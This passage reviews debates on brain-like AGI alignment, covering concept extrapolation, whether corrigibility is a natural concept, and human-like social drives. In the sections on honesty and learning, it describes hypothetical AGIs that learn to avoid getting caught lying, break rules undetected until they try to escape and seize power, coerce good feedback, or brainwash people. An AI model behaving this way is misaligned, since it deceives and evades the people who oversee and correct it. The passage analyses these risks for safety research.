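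Armstrong now calls the goal "value generalisation" and divides it into three parts: recognizing that a situation is new in a way that matters for values, finding the features that bear on the decision, and reaching a good decision that the AI then criticizes and improves. To illustrate the second part, he gave the language model Claude Fable 5 a story in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs a "fellow" who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and denies that the fellow is human. Claude answered that the fellow was human. Its answer mentioned Diogenes, who is said to have mocked Plato's similar definition with a plucked chicken, but not the possibility that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong grants that the wording was misleading, and a single trick question is weak evidence of a general inability.

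In all these tests, the experimenters knew the right answer in advance, and a person could understand the choice by looking at a picture. With Byrnes's AGI, nobody would know the right answer in advance, and people might not be able to understand its novel plans so easily. Armstrong acknowledges that although unlimited observation and computation would settle factual questions, extending values "involves moral choices that don't come free from mere observations". He aims only to find one of the extrapolations that are adequate and survivable. This is less demanding than finding the one true meaning of flourishing, but someone still has to judge which extrapolations qualify.

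A commenter in a question session about Aligned AI doubted that any method could be enough. The commenter imagined training an AI in an empty room with a chessboard and then letting it outside. Its trainers couldn't review everything it saw there or understand all the concepts it formed, so it would act far beyond its training however it extrapolated. Armstrong replied that an AI that knows human values are fragile will behave much more cautiously, and that this changes how the process unfolds. The commenter then asked how long such an AI should wait, given that there could always be values it had missed.

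Armstrong's answer weakens the objection, because a cautious AI need not go so far beyond its training all at once. But the AI needs a reason to be cautious. If it doesn't suspect that a value is missing, a mixture of its existing candidates won't protect that value. If it always suspects that one is missing, it faces the paralysis that Byrnes describes for conservative AGIs.

### Wentworth's natural abstractions

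Wentworth's hope concerns natural abstractions, which he describes as concepts that summarize information present in many places at once. His example is "daytime." If someone measures the brightness at many points in a neighborhood over many hours, the measurements rise and fall together, so a bright reading outside a house makes a bright reading outside the office very likely. "Daytime" is the name for what the measurements have in common. Different learners in the same world should tend to arrive at such concepts, because the same redundant information is available to all of them.

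Wentworth explained this in the comments on post 14, partly to correct Byrnes, who had thought Wentworth's program was about objects with definite locations in three-dimensional space. Byrnes had objected that "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" and "daytime" are hard to describe that way. Wentworth replied that his abstractions need not have a location.

Wentworth expects an AGI to have concepts that people lack but could learn. Someone from an isolated desert tribe may have no concept of snow, but would understand it when they saw it. If an AGI's new concepts are all like snow, Wentworth thinks it should be conceptually straightforward to model how people would reason about and value them.

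Byrnes tested this with "ems" (emulated minds), which are people's minds running on a computer. Suppose Byrnes has never heard of ems, and a stranger who knows how to make them asks for his permission. To decide whether he cares about their welfare, he would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts provoked his innate feelings of care. He thinks an AGI with humanlike drives could do the same, but giving it those drives would be his Social-instinct approach, which would arguably already solve the whole safety problem.

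Wentworth replied that the AI doesn't need those drives, only a good enough model of human reasoning to work out what value people would assign to an em. He would not want it to reason like a person about everything else, because he expects such an AI to do something catastrophically stupid, as people often do.

Byrnes doesn't think human valuing can be separated from the rest of human thinking, because he thinks deciding whether to care about ems uses the same mental activities as making sense of a confusing topic or proving a theorem. Wentworth's model of human valuing would then be a whole humanlike AGI, labeled as a subroutine and consulted by an outer AI. If the inner AGI never wanted anything bad or stupid, the outer AI would be redundant. If it did, the outer AI might not be able to recognize the mistake and stop it.

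In response, Wentworth described a person who designs a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. That person knows their own values well enough but fails to ask the right question about the world. An AI that designs machines beyond human understanding would need an equally superhuman ability to notice such problems. Byrnes answered that better training and review can reduce these oversights, and that no AI will be omniscient either.

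Armstrong and Wentworth left open the main question, which is whether whatever generates human values is separable from the rest of human reasoning. Wentworth expected, "weakly, not confidently", that it is. Neither cited evidence from psychology or neuroscience that would decide the question.

Even if Wentworth is right about the concepts, the octopus problem remains, because people could understand the octopuses perfectly and still disagree about whether their prosperity counts. A model of human reasoning could predict each person's verdict, but that verdict may depend on what the person has read and how the question is worded. The designers would still have to choose which verdict the AGI should act on.

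### Is corrigibility a natural concept?

Wentworth suggested that if corrigibility turned out to be a natural concept, designers might not need rigorous versions of many others. They could aim the AGI at corrigibility and let people correct its remaining mistakes.

In May 2026 Byrnes argued against this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He doubts that corrigibility has what Wentworth calls a True Name, a precise definition that stays accurate even under strong optimization. A corrigible AI must not manipulate its supervisor, so the definition must distinguish manipulation from good advice. Byrnes thinks people draw this distinction using intuitions about free will. They picture a person's wants as an uncaused source of action. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and say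 he manipulated that person.

Every want has causes, including biology, circumstances and conversations. The better an AGI can predict how each remark will change someone, the less use it has for the idea of an uncaused will. Byrnes therefore expects the concept of manipulation to influence the AGI less as its understanding improves. He adds that people who become skilled at influencing others usually keep doing it and call it counsel or leadership.

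Byrnes also considers several replacements. Max Harms has suggested penalizing an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Byrnes objects that even true information can change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty covers only ultimate values, so the AI could still mention that a store is closed. He added that he does worry about an AI warping his values with a series of true facts. Another proposal is an AI that gives information and doesn't care what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be a poor teacher, because explaining something new and unintuitive requires wanting the listener to understand it.

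This matters for Wentworth's shortcut because an AGI could easily learn how people use the word "manipulation" and still find nothing in its mature model of the world that matches it. Some commenters thought Byrnes had given up too much. One pointed out that deception can be described without reference to free will, as a speaker with their own aims causing false beliefs that the listener then acts on. That description covers lies and misleading half-truths, but it helps less with a persuader who says only true things and leaves the listener better informed.

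In his own, more ambitious reply, Wentworth says he thinks general intelligence works by dividing problems into subproblems and passing them to parts of itself. A part that must dry a sweater could do so faster by taking over the part that is supposed to make sure the sweater looks nice. An intelligence whose parts did this constantly would accomplish little, so any strong AGI must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural solution, and that it would be the True Name of corrigibility. He admits that his argument doesn't show what the solution is.

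Byrnes answered that human minds don't contain such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater keeps the evening's plans in the back of their mind, much as a person looking at one corner of a painting remains aware of the rest. Wentworth replied that people do lose sight of their larger goals, and Byrnes responded that they usually notice later and learn from it. Byrnes thinks this suggests only the obvious plan for corrigibility, which is for the AI to keep its supervisor's preferences in mind.

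Wentworth's analogy has another weakness. The parts of one mind share a goal, which determines when one part has interfered improperly with another. An AGI and its supervisor share no such standard unless someone has already given the AGI the right values. The supervisor's own long-term goals are also unsettled, which is why Byrnes finds manipulation so hard to define.

### Proving what an AGI wants

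Ideally, programmers could prove that an AGI has the motivation they intended. Byrnes thinks they probably can't, because the things they care about are fuzzy and the AGI's world-model keeps changing. Post 14 still discusses two routes.

The first approach is to define the objects in the world unambiguously, translate the AGI's understanding into those terms, and prove theorems about its goals. Wentworth accepts this as a description of his work, as long as "objects" includes abstractions like daytime. One commenter preferred to force the AGI to think in terms of objects in three-dimensional space from the start. That would stop it from confusing happy people with pictures of happy people, but the commenter conceded that it would probably not count ems (emulated human minds) as people unless someone programmed it to.

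The second route starts with a world-model that people can read, such as Cyc, a database with hundreds of thousands of human-labeled concepts. Programmers would match its entries to patterns in the AGI's world-model. Byrnes expects an approximate match at best, in which several entries in one model correspond to several in the other and each model lacks some of the other's concepts. He takes some encouragement from programs that have learned to translate between languages without any example translations. Perhaps two world-models can also be matched by their internal structure alone. He calls this "the faintest glimmer of hope" and does not see how to turn an approximate match into a rigorous proof.

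Armstrong doesn't expect proof to remove the need for extrapolation either. A proof relates formal terms to one another, and its guarantee holds only while those terms keep corresponding to the same things in the world. Even if someone proves that an AGI will always obey "informed human feedback", someone must still decide what counts as "informed" and "human" in a world of emulated minds.

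## Whether an AGI's values should be fixed or keep changing

In his later work, Byrnes treats concept extrapolation as one side of a dilemma. An AGI that stops learning what to want has to apply old concepts to new situations. But if it keeps learning, it will end up wanting whatever its feedback rewards, which may not be what the programmers meant, even for a familiar value like honesty.

### Honesty and not getting caught

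Suppose people label the AGI's statements as honest or dishonest. They can label as dishonest only the lies they notice. If, for example, the AGI makes 1,000 statements, 100 of them are lies, and people catch 60, then the rule "lying is bad" predicts 100 dishonest labels and is wrong about 40 of them. The rule "getting caught lying is bad" predicts every label correctly. Learning from these labels therefore favors the second rule, and more labels of the same kind favor it further.

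In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post from August 2025, Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn to be honest before it learned to avoid getting caught lying. If so, programmers might not be able to keep it honest by stopping the training early. Both rules require the AGI to model what the other person believes, so honesty isn't obviously simpler. Getting caught also has an immediate effect, because the other person becomes annoyed, and Byrnes is "pretty sure" that the AGI would learn to avoid that first.

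Labeled videos avoid part of this difficulty, because a viewer can know that Alice is deceiving Bob even if Bob never finds out. But they bring back the first-person problem: the AGI may not apply the lesson to itself. One commenter suggested that an AGI that noticed its similarity to Alice would conclude that its own deception was bad too. Byrnes replied that it could consistently think deception was bad for Alice and good for itself. An AGI that wanted to follow human norms would treat Alice's case as weak evidence about its own, but the programmers would first have to make it want to follow those norms.

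People do make this jump. Someone whose friends all start wearing green lipstick may want to wear it too. Byrnes thinks research on human social instincts might explain how this happens. Another possibility is to find the AGI's representation of itself and edit its thoughts accordingly, but he isn't sure how to do either.

### Learning too much or too little

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would have two learning algorithms running at once. One updates its beliefs, as when someone tells it that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. He expects the second to resemble temporal difference learning, which in its textbook form adjusts the estimated value *V* of a situation *s* after each step:

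*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. Setting α to zero stops the AGI's desires from updating while its beliefs continue to change. Byrnes doesn't think programmers can stop the AGI from updating its beliefs too, because it needs to do so to accomplish anything important.

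Byrnes calls it "over-sculpting" when an AGI's desires are updated too much. The updates bring the desires closer to the reward function, including its errors. If human feedback is part of that function, the AGI may discover that it can force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

Under-sculpting means updating the AGI's values too little. A minor problem is that the AGI's final desires depend on the order in which it acquired them, and perhaps even on the random numbers used at the start of training. The major problem is concept extrapolation. Byrnes asks, for instance, whether a corrigible AGI should talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some associations of corrigibility and conflicts with others. A person would keep thinking about such a case and consulting their social instincts until they had a view. The AGI might form a preference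 almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that it has no feelings about, and become indifferent.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good". When people decide whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good to them. These moral reactions make the word seem easy to extend to new cases. An AGI with only the learned concept has no such reactions, so Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find blatant.

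One reader objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had argued in the post that strange scenarios aren't really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. But he replied that he might have been thinking about this point "kinda wrong". He also admits that his expectation of severe failures is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

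Another commenter pointed out that both problems can occur together, although the terms suggest a happy medium between them. An AGI could exploit flaws in its reward function while relying on outdated concepts.

### Two dilemmas and a tentative answer

Byrnes gave a shorter version of this argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), calling it the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". This dilemma concerns labels that train the AGI's immediate sense of what is good or bad. He added a "value drift dilemma" about whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad.

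| Dilemma | If values keep changing | If values stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral reaction updating | New technology eventually creates situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. | The world and the AGI's understanding change until its earlier training no longer means what it did. |
| Value drift | Nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. | The AGI can't grow morally, and its values are brittle when those changes come. |

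Byrnes says he kept going in circles, rejecting one plan because of one side of a dilemma, rejecting its replacement because of the other side, and concluding that no good solution existed. He now considers that a mistake, since people would face both dilemmas about their own future even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let the AGI's values keep changing, as human values already do, and to trust it to use its foresight to preserve the values it considers important.

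This trust is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that foresight can't reliably prevent drift. He now argues that a single superintelligent AGI could plan ahead, while human culture doesn't because nobody directs it. Such planning may help with the effects of a new technology, but it helps less with new ideas, since Byrnes says that philosophical thinking alone could severely change how an AGI understands the world. The AGI would also preserve what it considers important, which protects people only if its values are already good.

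A commenter proposed an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead and uses its present values to judge the result. It could then reject a change that would eventually lead to torture. The commenter wanted to avoid an AI that protected every arbitrary concept it started with, and thought the AI would need a decent starting point and some commitment to defer to human feedback. This proposal makes drift easier to notice, but the AI still needs some way to distinguish moral growth from corruption.

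### Compassion for someone you will never meet

Programmers could also pause some updates and allow others. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this, and illustrates it with a story in which Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him secret deals. On the first day, he can save 100,000 people from HIV by putting an annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get his spouse a small bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens, and he refuses.

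An AGI in a lab might instead begin by breaking small rules without getting caught. Each success brings a reward, so it learns that undetected rule-breaking is good, and it may eventually try to escape and seize power. Byrnes explains the difference by saying that he finds the thought of suffering aliens unpleasant in itself. His brain learned to recognize other people from faces, voices and touch. He hypothesizes that this recognizer updates only when a person is physically present but still responds to thoughts of absent people, which is why he doesn't unlearn compassion for a friend in another city.

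One commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep accepting Omega's deals and thought fear of punishment explains more of human decency than Byrnes allows. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such motivation is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

In July 2026 Byrnes corrected the lesson he had drawn from the story. He had come to associate paused learning with kindness, but pausing by itself produces things like phobias. A person terrified of spiders may remain terrified after thousands of harmless encounters. The Omega case turns out well because the reward depends on the right thing, which is whether he believes the aliens are happy.

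### Why Byrnes finds human-like drives less hopeless

The correction makes choosing the reward function more important than choosing when to stop learning. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes says that confidence in a Social-instinct AGI would come from understanding the process that produced its goals, even without knowing those goals in advance. The AGI would judge new cases, such as emulated minds, much as a person does. Humans show that social instincts can sometimes produce kindness, whereas nature contains no example of a Controlled AGI. Byrnes adds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too.

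Byrnes concentrates on two drives from *Social drives 1*. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when they think a friend or someone they admire is feeling good, and bad when they think that person is suffering. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend or admired person is thinking about them. It makes people want their friends to like them, and it develops into pride, a self-image and respect for social norms. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives to enjoy enemies' suffering and to provoke them, if he could do so without damaging the rest.

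By itself, Sympathy Reward might lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to counter this, because it makes people care about others' preferences as well as their pleasure. He proposes that both drives come from a brain circuit, which he sketches in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The circuit has to connect innate reactions to an unlabeled world-model, so that the pattern of activity for "someone is insulting me" triggers the right response. Programmers would face the same problem with an AGI.

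Even a good copy of these drives wouldn't guarantee humanlike behavior. The AGI wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain can hold. Byrnes also expects researchers to understand the human circuits only partially. Programmers would therefore need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which he says no one has written yet. Raising the AGI in a loving family can't replace the drives, since a rock raised that way wouldn't acquire human values. A good upbringing also can't keep the AGI's values from changing later, because it will keep learning once it is out in the world.

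### The truth-seeking AGI

Byrnes's preferred version is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would take pride in working out what is true and telling people, even when they didn't want to hear it.

He sees two ways for an AGI to acquire such pride, which he illustrates with a wine connoisseur named Bob. Bob may take up wine because people he admires like it. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being like them. The first route is risky for an AGI. If it wants the approval of a man named Hugh, every success involves Hugh expressing approval, but some may not involve honesty. It will probably learn to make a good impression, which is the same problem as learning not to get caught.

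Byrnes therefore favors the second route. He would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that these develop into pride in honesty and clarity, which is how he explains his own scrupulousness. He is still unsure about the mechanism, and his imaginary Pessimist calls the plan a "convoluted Rube Goldberg" scheme that may not survive large changes in power and technology.

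The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites. It would think about how to protect the world from an out-of-control superintelligence and discuss the options with people. This would postpone some of the changes that strain its values, because it would start work on the problem before anyone deployed radically new technology.

Byrnes writes that he hates this plan but that his other ideas seem worse. He thinks protection would probably require drastic and unpalatable action, and that people might not believe an AGI that told them so. An AGI that cared too much about the future might escape and act on its own, while one that cared too little wouldn't concentrate on what matters. Byrnes tentatively thinks a level of concern between these could work, because some people seem to have it.

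### Which beings count

Sympathy Reward applies only to beings that the AGI responds to as it would to a person. Byrnes worries about false negatives, such as indifference to human welfare, and false positives, such as spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He uses "false" to mean only "different from what the designers hoped for," so the problem of the superintelligent octopuses remains.

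Human instincts don't settle such cases either. Some people care about flies and others don't, and someone may begin to care about bees after reading a blog post. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI to care about people, and to let animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. The octopuses would then depend on human opinion unless the AGI came to see them as people.

Sympathy also gives people a reason to ignore suffering. Thinking about someone else's pain is unpleasant, so people can feel better by looking away, deciding that the person is an enemy or unimportant, or convincing themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward partly counteracts this, because people like to see themselves as compassionate.

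A commenter noted that for most of history, people lived beside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery, and argued that culture and deliberate reasoning have contributed more to morality than Byrnes suggests. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that every moral movement appeals to some innate feeling. But he accepted that those feelings conflict and that their final result is "perhaps underdetermined". On that view, a Social-instinct AGI would judge a new kind of being in a humanlike way, but two such AGIs could reach different verdicts, as people do.

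### Honesty without equals

People are often honest when someone might catch them lying, but a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover. If it craved admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether this would make the plan fail, and he has a Pessimist and an Optimist argue the two sides.

The Optimist says that pride doesn't need a real audience. People try to live up to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't plot to brainwash the character. Byrnes says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he's confident that he's right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

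The Pessimist answers that people start to think and act badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so pride may need occasional correction from others. This brings back the updating dilemma, since correction keeps the AGI's values in touch with people but also rewards it for appearing good. The Optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motivations can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup. His evidence is introspection and a few historical figures, none of whom had a superintelligence's power over everyone else.

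The two drives may also conflict. An AGI that wants people to feel bliss and also wants to respect their norms might gradually shift the norms until they permit the bliss. The Optimist expects the AGI to notice this and object. He adds that infinitely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and infinitely weak sympathy would do nothing, so sympathy of some strength in between should influence the AGI without taking over. But a strength that is balanced while the AGI is weak may not stay balanced once the AGI can rewrite a whole culture, and Byrnes doesn't know what the right strength is.

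### A bet on one view of ethics

A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts objected that the social-instinct plan assumes a particular view of what morality is. If there are objective moral truths, an AGI's initial instincts matter less than whether it can discover those truths and be motivated by them. The commenter wanted people either to delay AGI until philosophers had settled the question or to find a plan that works whichever view is right. They also thought people might decide, after enough reflection, that they want artificial pleasure above all. A humanlike AGI might reach the same conclusion about itself and use the universe for its own pleasure instead of ours.

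Byrnes replied that he didn't see how the plan bets on one view, and that he defends it only as possibly the least bad plausible option. He doubts that reflection would make him accept a future without friendship or compassion. He also argues that even a selfish agent must first want something, and that its wants come from innate drives. This means programmers can't avoid choosing a starting point, but it doesn't show that reflection from a humanlike one would lead to moral truth, if there is such a thing.

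The commenter suggested studying how people came to do philosophy and using the results to design an AGI that does it well. They expected this to be difficult because nobody yet understands what makes philosophical reasoning correct. They also feared that developers would just assume a brain-like AGI could do philosophy well.
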